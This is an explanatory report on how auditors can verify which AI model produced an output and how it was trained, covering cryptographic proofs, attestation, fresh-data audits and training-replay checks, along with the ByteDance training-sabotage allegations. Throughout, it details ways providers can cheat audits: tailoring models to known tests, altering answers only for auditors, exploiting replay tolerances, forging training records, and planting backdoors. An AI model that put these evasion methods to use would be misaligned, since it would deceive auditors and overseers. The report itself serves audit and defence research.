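The verifier confirms that this formula gives 2 for a = 0 and 9 for a = 1, which add up to 11. Then the verifier picks a random value for a, say 5, for which the formula gives 37. The provider now has to show that g(5, 0) and g(5, 1) add up to 37, so a sum of four terms has become a sum of two.

A provider that falsely claimed a total of 12 would have to send a different straight-line formula. Two different lines meet at most once, so choosing the value of a at random from a huge range almost certainly leaves the provider with another false claim to prove. Each round halves the number of terms, and at the end the verifier checks a single value against the commitment. A sum of a billion terms takes about 30 rounds. Random masking keeps the provider's messages from revealing the parameters.

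### What a proof costs

Proofs are quick to check but slow to produce. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) timed the proof system zkLLM on Llama-2-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters. One pass through the model took 388 seconds to prove and 2.4 seconds to verify, and the proof was only 183 kilobytes. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, November 2026) reported slower proving with a later version of the code and an input of 2,048 tokens. Proving one of the model's 32 layers took 47.8 seconds, which implies about 25 minutes for the whole model.

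Newer systems prove a whole generated reply at once instead of proving each token's pass separately. One of them, DeepProve, proves 86 tokens a minute for the 270-million-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3, according to its developers. Xia and colleagues reran a slower configuration and measured 57 tokens a minute, close to the 64 the developers had reported for it.

The company Attestable reports the fastest speed, 53 tokens a second on one GPU, for Gemma 4 31B, a model more than a hundred times larger. noze pointed out in *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* that by 12 August the company had not said which proof system it used. Outsiders therefore could not check whether a false proof might pass, which matters more to an auditor than the speed.

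Proving a prediction takes much less computation when the forecasting model is small. Xia and colleagues timed a proof of one training step for a logistic regression with 513 parameters, a type of model that lenders use to estimate the chance of default. The proof took 0.16 seconds on an ordinary processor, and a training step involves more arithmetic than a prediction. They also cite a GPU system that produced 9.5 proofs a second for a convolutional network, a type of model often used on images. Even a slow proof would be practical for the electricity consultancy, because it issues one forecast a day and has all night to prove it.

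The proof applies to the rounded model, which may behave differently from the original. *Seal, Then Sample* (Lim and Yong, 2026) reports that a rounded version of a language model chose the same next token as the original about 85% of the time. The provider should therefore get the rounded version approved and serve customers with it.

The auditor also has to check that the proof is tied to the approved parameters. In the version of zkLLM that Xia and colleagues tested, someone could change the parameters and the proof would still pass. The fault is in the code rather than the mathematics, but a customer who saw only a valid proof would not know about it. Xia and colleagues also describe an attack in which a provider commits to parameters that make a large model perform only a small model's computation. The proof is valid because the provider ran the model it committed to.

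### Committing to everything and opening a little

Anchuri and colleagues designed a faster protocol that proves less. The provider runs the model and records every activation. It hashes the activations in groups, then repeatedly hashes the results together until a single hash, called the root, covers them all. This structure, a Merkle tree, lets the provider later reveal one value and show that it belongs under the root by supplying a few neighbouring hashes.

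The provider sends the root with its answer. Only then does the auditor choose a random path back through the network, with one neuron (a unit that computes one activation) in each layer. For each neuron on the path, the provider reveals its activation, the activations that feed into it and the approved parameters that connect them. The auditor repeats the calculation:

aⱼ = φ(Σ wᵢⱼaᵢ)

Here aⱼ is the neuron's activation, the aᵢ are the activations feeding into it, the wᵢⱼ are the parameters, and φ is a fixed function that the network applies to each sum. If the inputs are 4 and 1, the parameters are 0.5 and −1, and φ leaves positive numbers unchanged, the neuron's activation should be 1.

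The auditor follows a whole path because two related models often have nearly the same activations in their early layers. A check on one random neuron could easily fall in those layers and detect no difference. The path also ends at the input, which the auditor knows.

For Llama-2-7B, committing to the activations took 5.8 milliseconds and verification took 12.4. The proof is about 3.4 megabytes, nearly 20 times the size of zkLLM's, because it includes the revealed activations and parameters. Revealing them also means the protocol does not keep the model fully secret.

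The guarantee is strongest against a provider that runs another model and honestly records that model's activations. Anchuri and colleagues compared the chat version of Llama-2-7B with its base model, and the activations differed measurably in every layer they tested. They also tried to forge activations by gradually adjusting them, and none of about 3.5 million path checks came close to passing.

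A more careful provider could falsify very few values. If it falsifies one neuron in a layer of 4,096, a random path has a 1 in 4,096 chance of passing through that neuron. The auditor would need about 12,000 paths for a 95% chance of catching the change, and the proofs would take up gigabytes. Anchuri and colleagues leave open the problem of protecting against arbitrary forgeries of language-model output.

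Lim and Yong combine sampling with full proofs. They divide the computation into chunks, commit to the values passed between them, and prove the first chunk, the last chunk and a random sample of the rest. For Llama-2-70B, proving 5 of 163 chunks took 1,259 seconds on a computer with 2 terabytes of memory. A single false chunk in the middle has a 3 in 161 chance of being in the sample, so the auditor would need 160 independent audits to have a 95% chance of finding it. *VeriLLM* (2025) describes a combination that takes less computation, in which anyone can rerun randomly chosen parts of the committed computation and a full proof is needed only to settle a dispute.

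Some protocols derive the sample from the commitment itself instead of letting the auditor draw it. This saves a message but lets a cheat try one commitment after another until the sample misses the forgery. Lim and Yong measured 12.5 milliseconds per attempt on the small model GPT-2. At that speed, a cheat would need 100 attempts on average, or 1.25 seconds, to get past a sample that catches a forgery 99% of the time. To prevent this, the auditor has to accept only one commitment for each prediction and draw the sample afterwards.

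### Letting the chip vouch for the model

Attestation replaces most of this mathematics with trust in a chip maker. The maker builds a secret signing key into each chip and publishes a certificate for the matching public key. When the server starts, the chip hashes the software it loads. The auditor sends a fresh random number, and the chip signs it together with the hashes, so the provider cannot reuse an old signature. The auditor then checks the signature and the maker's certificate, and compares the hashes with the approved ones. The chip also runs the program in a trusted execution environment, which shields it from the rest of the computer.

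Checking only the code would miss altered parameters like those at Two Sigma, so the program should also check the parameters' hash each time it loads them.

Attestation is fast enough for everyday use. *Optimistic TEE-Rollups* (2025), a design for NVIDIA's H100 chip, adds random zero-knowledge checks and still reached 99% of the throughput of an ordinary centralised service in simulations. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) propose running the audit inside the protected hardware, without the provider revealing its parameters or the auditor revealing the test questions. Users can then verify that they are talking to the model that passed.

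Attestation looks like the most practical of the four methods for X's feed. Replay would expose users' private data to the auditor, and full proofs would probably be too slow for a busy social network. Tang points to operating systems, many of which now have reproducible builds, so anyone who compiles the same source code gets a program with the same hash. Musk's reviewers could compile the published code and compare its hash with the one that X's chips sign.

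But the provider usually owns the servers, and attestation is weakest against someone who can open them up. In 2025 academic researchers showed that a cheap device fitted between a server's processor and its memory could defeat the protection on several kinds of chip and, in some cases, extract signing keys. With such a key, a provider could sign a statement that it is running the approved model while running a different one. noze notes that the H100's declared protection excludes sophisticated physical attacks. Attestation is therefore much better at ruling out tampering by an outside hacker, or by an employee with no access to the machines, than by the provider. Keeping the servers in a building that someone else controls would make tampering by the provider harder.

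| Method | What the auditor needs | Reported cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | The parameters, plus a shared seed, activations or a record of running conditions | Rerunning a sample of predictions | The provider must reveal its model to the auditor |
| Zero-knowledge proof | A commitment to the approved parameters | 388 seconds for one pass of Llama-2-7B | Slow for large models, and it covers only the rounded version |
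| Sampled commitments | Commitments to the parameters and activations | 5.8 milliseconds and 3.4 megabytes for Llama-2-7B | Small forgeries usually escape |
| Attestation | The approved hashes and the chip maker's certificate | About 1% of throughput in simulations | Physical access to the chip |

### Unsound models and missing predictions

None of the four methods checks whether the approved model is itself trustworthy. If someone planted a backdoor before approval, the provider can still give a valid proof that every harmful output came from the approved model. A replay of BestPetting's winning entry, for example, would have reproduced the copied answers exactly. The test used to approve a model may also be a poor guide to its performance on new data. Proofs about training could show how the parameters were produced, but they require even more computation.

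A valid proof for one prediction also doesn't show which other predictions the provider left out. Suppose a language model has a 10% chance of forecasting a recession each time it runs. A provider that wants that forecast can run the approved model with 22 different seeds, which gives it a 90% chance of getting the forecast at least once. It can then publish that run with a genuine proof. To prevent this, the customer or the auditor has to choose the seed, and the provider has to log every run.

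X could likewise attest only to the servers that handle its reviewers' accounts, and use different software to rank posts for everyone else. Tang raises a similar problem with AI companies' safety tests, where outsiders cannot confirm that the tested system is the one they are using "or that the transcript is complete". X could address this by sending each user a signed receipt for every feed and entering the same receipt in an append-only log. Users could then look for their own receipts in the log, and a missing one would be evidence that X had hidden that feed from its auditors.

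## Certified models that fail on fresh data

Even when a provider can prove that its approved model produced every prediction, customers still depend on the test used to approve it. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) showed that a provider who sees the test cases early enough can pass a cryptographically sound audit with a model that is useless to customers. In one attack, the model scored over 99% on the auditor's data but under 30% on new data of the same kind, compared with about 50% for random guessing on yes-or-no questions.

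### Seeing the test before fixing the model

Some auditing schemes let a provider prove that a model has a property, such as accuracy or fairness, without revealing the model. In the weak version, the auditor first sends the test cases or names a public dataset. The provider then trains a model, publishes a commitment to it, and gives a zero-knowledge proof that the committed model reached the required score on those cases. The auditor certifies the model, and customers can later check that each prediction comes from it.

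Every proof in this sequence is valid, but the provider chose its model after seeing the test. It can prepare training data that teaches the model to answer the test cases correctly and behave quite differently on all other cases. An insurer could certify a model that judges the auditor's sample of claims correctly and rejects nearly all others. Luck and colleagues simulated this with US employment data. Their model gave almost every new case the unfavourable answer, but its rate of unfavourable answers on the audit cases stayed close to that of an honestly trained model.

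A further proof that the provider trained the model correctly does not help, because the provider did run the training program correctly, but on forged data. A simple comparison of the training data with the audit data does not help either. Luck and colleagues tried two standard statistical tests, one for a difference in averages and one for a difference in spread, and neither detected the forgery. The forged data matched the audit data more closely than honest data did. An auditor could treat a suspiciously close match as a warning, but the provider could avoid the warning by making the match less close.

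The most extreme results come from decision trees, which sort cases by a series of threshold questions and can easily memorise a test. The attack was weaker on neural networks. On the employment data, they averaged 88.82% on the audit cases, enough to pass an audit that required 85% but not one that required 99%. They averaged 69.83% on new cases.

Luck and colleagues examined nine published schemes and found six at least partly exposed. In three of the six, the provider supplies the data behind the certificate, although one of these schemes explicitly assumes that the provider does so honestly. The other three allow tests on public datasets, which a provider can study beforehand. Luck and colleagues stress that the cryptography in these schemes is not broken. It proves a model's score on one dataset, but customers care about how the model performs on later cases.

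### Committing first, drawing the cases afterwards

The repair is to reverse the order, so that the provider publishes a commitment to its finished model before the auditor draws test cases at random from the population the model will serve. The provider then proves the model's score on these cases as before. It cannot have fitted the model to cases that had not yet been drawn, and the commitment stops it from switching models after seeing them.

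One of the nine schemes already worked in this order. In that scheme, the customer also commits to the test cases in advance, and both sides put down a deposit. The provider loses its deposit if it cannot prove the promised accuracy.

The auditor can't safely reuse cases the provider has seen, so it has to keep collecting new ones, use heavier cryptography to hide them even during the proof, or test the model on customers' real queries while it is in service. Fresh cases also can't fix schemes that certify that training protected the privacy of the people in the data, because the provider necessarily chooses that data.

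### How many fresh cases

A model's score on n random cases will differ somewhat from its true accuracy, which is its accuracy over the whole population. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, limits the chance that the two differ by ε or more:

P(|measured − true| ≥ ε) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²)

If the auditor wants this chance to be at most δ, the number of cases must satisfy

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

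For a margin of five percentage points at 95% confidence, ε and δ are both 0.05. The formula gives 3.689 / 0.005, or 738 cases. Halving the margin quadruples the number of cases needed.

| Margin at 95% confidence | Fresh cases | Time at one forecast a day |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 185 | 6 months |
| 5 points | 738 | 2 years |
| 2 points | 4,612 | 13 years |
| 1 point | 18,445 | 50 years |

Catching a gross fraud takes far fewer cases. A model with a true accuracy of 30% has about a 6 in a million chance of getting ten out of ten fresh cases right.

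Luck and colleagues use the same inequality with a stricter standard. With 10,000 cases and a margin of two percentage points, the chance of a wrong verdict is below 0.1%. If the provider promises an error rate of at most 5%, the auditor passes any model with a measured rate of up to 7% and can be confident that its true rate is at most 9%.

The inequality holds however the model works and however large the population is. It also holds for any true accuracy, which makes it cautious. By comparison, the usual bell-curve approximation needs at most 385 cases for the five-point margin. The inequality applies only if the provider fixed the model before the draw, the auditor drew each case independently from the population of cases customers will bring, and the auditor knows the right answers.

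The audit's guarantee also covers only one attempt. A single audit of 738 cases has at most a 2.5% chance of overstating a model's accuracy by five points or more. If the provider can retry with new cases each time, the chance of at least one such overstatement in 20 attempts rises to as much as 40%. The auditor therefore has to limit the attempts and publish the failures.

### Forecasts and changing conditions

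Forecasts can be tested on fresh cases as they occur. If the electricity consultancy commits to its model on 1 January, it cannot have trained the model on February's demand, because nobody knows it yet. The auditor can wait for the demand figures instead of keeping test data hidden, but must count every forecast.

The wait is often impractically long. If the auditor counts a forecast as correct when it comes within 1,000 megawatts of actual demand, the consultancy produces one case a day and needs two years to produce 738. Those cases are also not independent, since a cold snap can spoil a whole week of forecasts. If the correlation between consecutive days' results is 0.5 and halves with each additional day, each day counts as only about a third of an independent case, and the wait grows to six years. By then the firm will probably have refitted its model several times, so the certificate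 would apply to a version no longer in use.

Test cases also stop representing customers' cases when conditions change. If the electricity model is right on 95% of ordinary days and 60% of days with extreme weather, its accuracy is about 93% in a test period where 5% of days are extreme. If extreme days later make up 30% of the year, its accuracy falls to 84.5%, even though the model has not changed.

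To tell a score drop caused by changed conditions from tampering, the auditor can have the provider rerun the committed model on the original test cases. If it gets the old score, the model hasn't changed, but the conditions may have. If they have, rival models should also have got worse on the same days. Testing only on recent forecasts reveals a change in conditions sooner, but the result is much less precise. With 90 independent cases, the margin at 95% confidence is 14 points.

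### One reversed decision in a good average

A model can pass a test on fresh cases and still give one person the decision its provider wants. In *Adversarial Multiplicity*, Chou, Huynh and colleagues (2026) edited the parameters of models that predict loan repayment, income or rearrest. With one exception, they could reverse the decision for any person in the data used to score the models, while keeping the overall score within 1% of the original. A flexible model has so many parameters that a set of edits can cancel out for everyone except the target.

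The provider can sometimes get the same result without editing anything, by training thousands of reasonable models and keeping a convenient one. Among models within 1% of the best score, Chou and colleagues found at least one that reversed the decision for 12.8% of applicants in a home-equity credit dataset and 48.5% in a much smaller German one. An auditor with the training data and code could discover edited parameters but would find nothing wrong with a hand-picked model, because retraining it from that code and data gives the same model.

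A lender that commits to its model before a customer applies cannot tailor the model to that customer. For models in continuous use, Chou and colleagues recommend keeping dated versions, so that a court or regulator can judge a disputed decision by the version that produced it. For one-off analyses, such as expert evidence in a trial, they recommend registering in advance which models the analyst will try. They reviewed 54 laws, guidance documents and standards and found no field that requires this.

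### Answers altered only for the auditor

A regulator that cannot demand commitments or proofs has to rely on queries, which the provider may recognise and answer differently. According to a 2025 Reuters report cited in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, Meta tracked the search terms that Japanese regulators used to find scam advertisements in its public ad library, ran those searches itself and deleted the ads it found.

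One defence is for the auditor to collect some of the right answers in advance. In *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*, Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025) studied an auditor checking whether a model approves two groups of people at similar rates. A provider with an unfair model can pass by changing some of the model's answers, but these changes usually introduce errors. The auditor therefore checks the answers against the true outcomes of a private set of cases, and flags the provider if there are more errors than a good model would make if its answers were left unchanged.

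The auditor's data set has to stay private. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues prove that a provider who knows what the auditor expects can always choose answers that look both fair and honest, so a public benchmark offers no protection.

A provider can cheat even when the audit set is private. In experiments on census records and photographs of celebrities, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues found that a provider could hide a gap of 10 to 20 percentage points between groups by altering its answers. They then set the limit on errors at the error rate of the best model they could train, and increased the number of audit cases from 100 to 5,000. When the task was to detect whether a celebrity was smiling, the gap a provider could hide within that limit shrank towards zero. On another photograph task and on predicting employment, a provider could still hide part of the gap however many cases the auditor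 used.

Tampering is easier to detect on easy tasks, where good models rarely make mistakes and extra ones stand out. On a harder task, an untampered model might make 150 errors in 1,000 cases while the auditor tolerates 200. The provider can then add 50 errors, all in one group of 500, and move that group's approval rate by 10 points. Testing more cases measures the error rate more precisely but does not close the gap between the model's real error rate and the tolerated one. Goyal and colleagues found a similar limit when they tried to detect swapped responses, where going beyond about 100 queries per model brought little improvement. This kind of check would be very weak for forecasts of stock returns, which are often wrong even when nobody has tampered with them.

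### Hiding which answers the auditor reads

In August 2026, Godinot and three colleagues proposed the oblivious audit, which stops the provider from concentrating its changes on the cases that affect the result. In an ordinary audit of 400 people, split equally between two groups, a provider whose approval gap is one percentage point above the limit can pass by changing two answers.

In the oblivious version, the provider and the auditor first agree on a much longer list of cases. The provider answers all of them and commits to the answers. The auditor then reads a random sample using private information retrieval, a cryptographic method that hides from the provider which entries the auditor reads. To read an entry, the auditor sends an encrypted row of numbers, with a 1 at that entry's position and a 0 everywhere else. The provider multiplies each number by the corresponding answer and adds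 up the results, all without decrypting anything. The total is the encrypted answer, which only the auditor can decrypt.

Some of the auditor's cases are check cases, whose real answers it has already obtained elsewhere, for instance by posing as an ordinary customer. If the provider alters m of the N answers on the list, the auditor has k check cases, and each has a chance q of going unrecognised, the chance of catching the provider is

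1 − (1 − qm/N)^k

*Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits* applies this formula to a provider that has to hide half of its approval gap. In a dataset on criminal defendants, with race as the protected attribute, the provider would have to alter 39 of 1,389 answers in an ordinary audit and 156 of 2,778 in an oblivious one. With q at 0.8, the oblivious audit raises the chance of detection from 68% to 90% with 50 check cases, and from 20% to 37% with ten. In a dataset of social media posts where the smaller group makes up only 8% of cases, the chance of detection stays below 3% even with 50 check cases.

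These figures probably overstate how well the method works. The 156 alterations would remove the entire gap across the list, which a provider might do to be sure of passing. A provider that accepted roughly an even chance of passing would need to remove only half the gap. It would then alter the same share of answers as in an ordinary audit, and the check cases would be no more likely to catch it.

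The cryptography adds little overhead. For a 128-kilobyte list, which can hold about a million yes-or-no answers, each reading took 1.1 milliseconds and 8 kilobytes of traffic. At that rate, reading 400 answers takes less than half a second, after a one-off setup. Running the model on the whole list, which the provider has to do, is likely to take more computation.

The provider still knows every case on the list, so it could answer all of them with a well-behaved model kept for audits. Only the check cases would then reveal the substitution. If the provider ran its model directly on encrypted queries, the auditor would not need to share a list, but this takes much more computation and often requires changes to the model.

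## Checking how a model was trained

In October 2024 ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, confirmed that it had dismissed an intern two months earlier for tampering with AI training. In a statement quoted by Futurism, the company wrote that he had "maliciously interfered with the model training tasks" of a research project in its commercial technology team. It denied that this had affected its commercial projects, online services or large models. It also said that a rumour of 8,000 affected GPUs and millions of dollars in losses was exaggerated, according to TechNode's *Doctoral intern dismissed for disrupting ByteDance AI training* (2024).

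### Two accounts of the same summer

ByteDance told its staff that November that the intern had written and altered code in June and July to attack the team's training tasks, because he was unhappy with how the team shared its computing resources. iFeng's *被字节开除的实习生、北大博士田柯宇，在世界模型领域创业* (2026) reports that he had repeatedly denied it and blamed other interns. The company sued him for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million), and a court ordered him to pay 500,000 yuan for breach of contract. An appeal was still undecided in mid-October 2026.

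That month the former intern, Tian Keyu, admitted on a podcast that he had used a program to stop or freeze another intern's jobs about five times in some ten days. He said that intern was taking computing time from others. Five former colleagues published far more serious allegations the same day, which Huxiu's *AI创业，道德有价值吗？* (2026) summarises. They allege that he interfered with two projects from March to late July. They also describe files from his personal directory that reversed the direction of training, or doubled the step size while the log showed normal values. Huxiu's *双面田柯宇* (2026) cautions that this is one side's account, which he had not yet publicly answered.

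The two accounts would leave different traces. A neural network learns in many small steps. At each step, the training program computes a gradient from a batch of examples. The gradient is a list of numbers showing how the model's error would change if each parameter rose slightly. The program then moves every parameter a little in the direction that reduces the error. From time to time, it saves a copy of all the parameters.

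Suppose one parameter is 0.500, its gradient is 2 and the step size is 0.005. The next value should be 0.500 − (0.005 × 2), or 0.490. Doubling the step would give 0.480, and reversing it would give 0.510. The log could show a step size of 0.005 in all three cases, but the saved copies of the model would differ. If someone only stopped the job, the copies saved before then would be correct. An auditor with the saved copies, the approved code and the batches could rerun a few steps to find out whether someone had altered the training or only stopped it.

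The auditor would need to know the order in which the program read the data. The colleagues allege that Tian made the shuffling depend on the current time so that nobody could repeat a faulty run. A training program should therefore record the order it actually used, since the order in its settings may be wrong.

Rerunning steps cannot identify who changed the code. To find out, the auditor needs a log of who wrote each file and who stopped each job, stored where the team cannot edit it. Files in someone's personal directory are strong evidence only if nobody else could have put them there. A frozen job proves little by itself, because large training runs often fail for innocent reasons. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) lists frozen jobs and invalid numbers among the common faults.

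### What a signature covers

Signing protects a model after training. In April 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, released the first full version of a model-signing tool developed with Google and other companies. The tool hashes every file in a model and lists the hashes in a manifest, which the maker signs. Anyone who downloads the model can check its files against the manifest.

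A manifest is useful because a model is rarely a single file. The electricity consultancy's model might consist of a parameter file, a settings file and a table for converting temperature readings. If someone edits the table, its hash no longer matches the one in the manifest, even though the parameters are unchanged.

The signature ties these files to whoever holds the signing key and reveals later changes, but it doesn't show what happened before the signing. If someone had reversed the training steps in June, a team could still have signed the ruined model in August, and every later check would have passed. The maker can add the hash of a dataset to the manifest, but this doesn't show that the training program used that dataset.

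### Proof-of-Learning and its tolerance

The former colleagues also allege that Tian passed off PixArt, an existing open-source image generator, as his own project's model when the team tested it. A record of the training run would help to settle such a dispute, since someone who has only downloaded a model has no run to show. Hengrui Jia and colleagues designed such a record, called Proof-of-Learning, in 2021. The trainer keeps intermediate copies of the parameters, the settings and a list of which examples went into each batch. A verifier picks some stretches of the run, repeats the training steps from the copy saved at the start of each, and compares the result with the trainer's next copy.

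Rounding differs between chips, so the verifier can't require an exact match. It instead measures the distance between the two sets of parameters, often as the square root of the sum of their squared differences, and accepts any distance below a tolerance.

A forger can exploit that tolerance. Suppose a thief has copied a finished model and the tolerance is a distance of 1. The thief makes up a random starting point 100 away from the stolen parameters and places 200 "saved copies" 0.5 apart on the straight line between them. The thief also doctors the training examples so that the gradients are almost zero and the parameters hardly move. A verifier who replays any stretch ends up about 0.5 from the next copy and accepts it. In 2022, Rui Zhang and colleagues published forgeries based on doctored examples that took much less computing than real training. A trainer who has to commit to the dataset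 beforehand can't doctor it later, but can still misuse the tolerance in other ways.

One weakness is that a single distance doesn't show how the differences are spread across the parameters. If rounding changes each of 25 million parameters by one unit, the distance is √25,000,000, or 5,000 units. A cheat could produce the same distance by changing one parameter by 5,000 units and matching the replay everywhere else.

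Su, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *OVIG*, measured how much tampering a distance check lets through. They simulated a provider that wants to change the model's answers to certain questions. At each training step, the provider shifts the honest gradient towards the wrong answer as far as the check allows. For each model, the researchers picked 100 target questions on which it was nearly undecided, which made the attack easier. The table shows how many of these answers the provider could change without failing the check.

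| Steps between saved copies | BERT-large (text) | Qwen3-4B (text) | ResNet-152 (images) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0% | 60% |
| 10 | 4% | 5% | 100% |
| 100 | 5% | 13% | 100% |
| 2,000 | 11% | 100% | 100% |

Longer stretches of training between saved copies make cheating easier, because rounding differences build up even in honest training and the verifier has to allow for them. In Su and colleagues' example of a million-step run, saving a copy after every step would take 90.6 tebibytes of storage.

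Testing the finished model would probably not have revealed the manipulation. In another experiment, which had no check in place, the provider changed all ten chosen answers, but the image model's overall accuracy fell only from 93.14% to 93.06%.

### ZkAudit

A zero-knowledge proof of training leaves no error tolerance to exploit, because it covers the exact whole-number arithmetic of every step. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) presents ZkAudit, a system that produces such proofs and then lets outsiders ask questions about the hidden data and model.

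The trainer first publishes a commitment to each training example. A public source of random numbers sets the order of the examples, which prevents the trainer from planting behaviour by reordering them. The trainer then proves, batch by batch, that each set of parameters follows from the previous one, and publishes a commitment to the final set. Later, an auditor can submit a question as a program that takes the data and parameters as inputs. The trainer runs it privately and publishes the answer with a proof that the program ran on the committed data and model.

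The system's numerical precision was limited, so crude rounding would distort the many tiny changes that training adds up. With rounding to the nearest value, the final accuracy of three image classifiers was within 0.7 percentage points of the accuracy from ordinary training.

For an image classifier with a few million parameters, proving one training step on one image took between 47.5 and 328 seconds, depending on the precision. Checking the proof took about 10 milliseconds. At the highest precision, proving one pass through 1,020 flower photographs would take one machine 93 hours.

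Waiwitlikhit and colleagues estimate that a trainer could prove a whole training run for as little as $282 while staying within 1% of ordinary accuracy. Answering questions about the result can cost less. Checking whether any of the 1,020 photographs resembled a copyright holder's work cost $108. Estimating an item's place in a film recommender's ranking to within one percentage point cost $10.59, and this can show whether the provider is suppressing the item. Testing how the recommendations would change under different training required a second proven run and cost $8,456.

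These figures are for small models, and a large language model has thousands of times as many parameters. But many forecasting models are also small. At the speed Xia and colleagues measured for a loan model with 513 parameters, proving 10,000 training steps would take less than half an hour.

### OVIG compares gradients

Su and colleagues' own method, OVIG, uses replay again but examines the differences more closely. It is meant for a firm that pays an outside provider to adapt an existing model. The firm publishes the starting model, the data, the settings and the random seeds, so the training has only one correct course. The provider trains the model, saves a copy at regular intervals and commits to all the copies. After the provider has committed, a public random number selects some of the intervals for a committee to replay.

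At the end of each interval, a committee member computes two gradients on the same batch of examples, one with the replayed parameters and one with the provider's. The member finds the difference between the two gradients for every parameter, sorts the differences by size and compares them with limits at 23 points, from the 1st percentile up to the largest. A close match on most values therefore can't make up for a large difference in a few. To set the limits, the researchers trained honestly on ten types of GPU, measured the differences and tripled them.

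The tests of OVIG used the three models in the table and the image generator Stable Diffusion, with only part of each model trained. In the main tests on Qwen3-4B, that part was 24.9 million of its 4 billion parameters. The simulated provider either took shortcuts, such as skipping a tenth of each batch or using lower precision than it had declared, or altered the training inputs. In each test it cheated in 200 of 1,000 intervals, and OVIG flagged all 200 and none of the other 800. Flagging all 200 is still consistent with a true miss rate of up to about 1.5%.

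Under OVIG, the provider that pushed the model towards wrong answers changed none of its answers, even with 2,000 steps between copies. Over 100 steps on Qwen3-4B, the push that OVIG allowed raised the wrong answer's score by an average of 0.0000034, compared with 0.62 when there was no check. At that rate, the increase would reach only 0.03 after a million steps.

Su and colleagues estimate that OVIG adds 14.3% to the computing for a million-step training run when five committee members replay 25 of its 500 intervals. The estimate excludes the one-off work of setting the limits. The saved copies take up 46 gibibytes.

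Replaying 5% of the intervals means that a provider who cheats in only one of them has a 95% chance of escaping. OVIG therefore requires the provider to put down a deposit, which it can lose if any interval fails. To deter a rational cheat, the deposit L must satisfy

L > (S + (1 − p)V) / (p − f) − R

where S is the computing cost saved by cheating, V is what the cheat is worth to the provider, p is the chance of detection, f is the chance that an honest provider fails and R is the provider's fee. Su and colleagues calculate a deposit of about $493 for their example. But if corrupting a trading model were worth $10 million to the provider, with p at 5% and f at 0.5%, the deposit would have to be about $211 million, less the fee. An employee with a grudge pays no deposit at all.

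False alarms also cost the provider money. When the researchers applied limits measured on one dataset to training on another, up to 1.1% of honest intervals failed. At that rate, if failures were independent, an honest provider would have a 24% chance of failing at least one of 25 checks and losing its fee. The firm should therefore set new limits for each dataset.

OVIG requires that most of the committee be honest and that the limits be measured honestly. The committee also sees the data and the saved parameters. OVIG does not cover attacks on the optimiser's stored state, such as the running averages that some training programs use to set the next step. A reversed step like the one alleged at ByteDance would be easier to catch, because the committee's replay would move in the opposite direction.

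### Training Witnesses

To replay a long interval, the auditor has to use their own computers. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) instead runs the replay on the trainer's computer, under the control of a sealed program, and gives the auditor a record that takes little computation to check.

At every training step, the program hashes the batch of data, the optimiser's state and a short summary of the parameters. It makes the summary by multiplying each parameter by a fixed random number and adding up the results. If three parameters are 3, 5 and 2 and the random numbers are 0.2, −0.7 and 0.4, the sum is −2.1. Changing the 5 to 5.1 changes the sum to −2.17. A cheat has to change at least two parameters to keep one such sum the same, and at least 101 to keep 100 sums the same.

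The record is an append-only log. Once the program has fixed the entry for a step, it computes a random-looking number from that entry and uses the number to decide whether to replay the step, so the trainer can't know beforehand which steps the program will replay. In the experiments, the program replayed 1% of the steps.

Liu and Sharma tested the system on language models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters. On two GPUs, it increased training time by at most 19% and memory use by at most 11%. It almost always detected when training data had been added, removed or swapped in amounts that earlier research had found were enough to poison a model.

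In those tests, the altered data was spread evenly over the run. If a trainer put all of it into a single step, a check that replayed 1% of the steps would have only a 1% chance of including that one, although the model might also learn less from the altered data that way.

The mathematical guarantee is also much weaker than the experimental results. If a cheat finds a change that leaves every sum the same, a replay compares only one randomly chosen parameter directly. For a change to 1,000 of 100 million parameters, the chance of detection at any one step is 1% × 0.00001, or one in ten million. Liu and Sharma used an optimiser to search for harmful changes that the summary would miss, but the summary detected every altered model they report.

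The system's main weakness is that the sealed program runs on the trainer's computer. Liu and Sharma disguise its code and assume that the trainer cannot alter it, imitate it or extract its keys. Their proofs allow for a cryptographic alternative, but they used the disguised program because it is faster. As with attestation, this assumption is hardest to accept when the company under suspicion owns the computer.

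An auditor can also use the record to check whether a particular text, such as a question from a public test, was in the training data. The program hashes every run of consecutive words, quickly computing each hash from the previous one. For example, if runs are three words long (real runs are longer) and the words have the codes 3, 1, 4 and 1, the first hash is 314. The program then drops the 3, multiplies the remaining 14 by ten and adds 1 to get 141. The auditor can hash a test question in the same way and look for a match, but a paraphrase would not match. The program also measures the size of the training code, so that a trainer can't hide large amounts of data there.

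### Faithful training on poisoned data

All these methods accept a model trained faithfully on poisoned data, a limit that Waiwitlikhit and colleagues acknowledge. If an attacker plants false documents in a dataset before the trainer commits to it, the commitment covers those documents too, and every training step is still computed correctly.

ZkAudit helps a little, because an auditor can use it to check whether the hidden data contains a known false document, but the auditor has to know what to look for. An attacker can also tamper with the starting model. Liu and Sharma give no guarantee about that model, so a backdoor in a downloaded model can survive further training even if the training record is flawless.

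One of the ByteDance allegations concerns this kind of tampering. The former colleagues say that Tian added noise to the parameters of a text encoder, a model that turned image captions into numbers for the training program. If the team had committed to those numbers after the encoder produced them, a replay or a proof of the training would have passed. But the encoder was a copy of Google's published flan-t5-xxl, so if the allegation is true, comparing its hash with the original's would have exposed the change.

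## Planted backdoors and hidden loyalties: what blind audits found

A flawless training record does not rule out a backdoor, so an auditor also has to search the finished model or its training data for behaviour that appears only under conditions someone else chose. In several recent studies, researchers planted such behaviour and then measured how well auditors or detection programs found it.

### Forecasts that go wrong on cue

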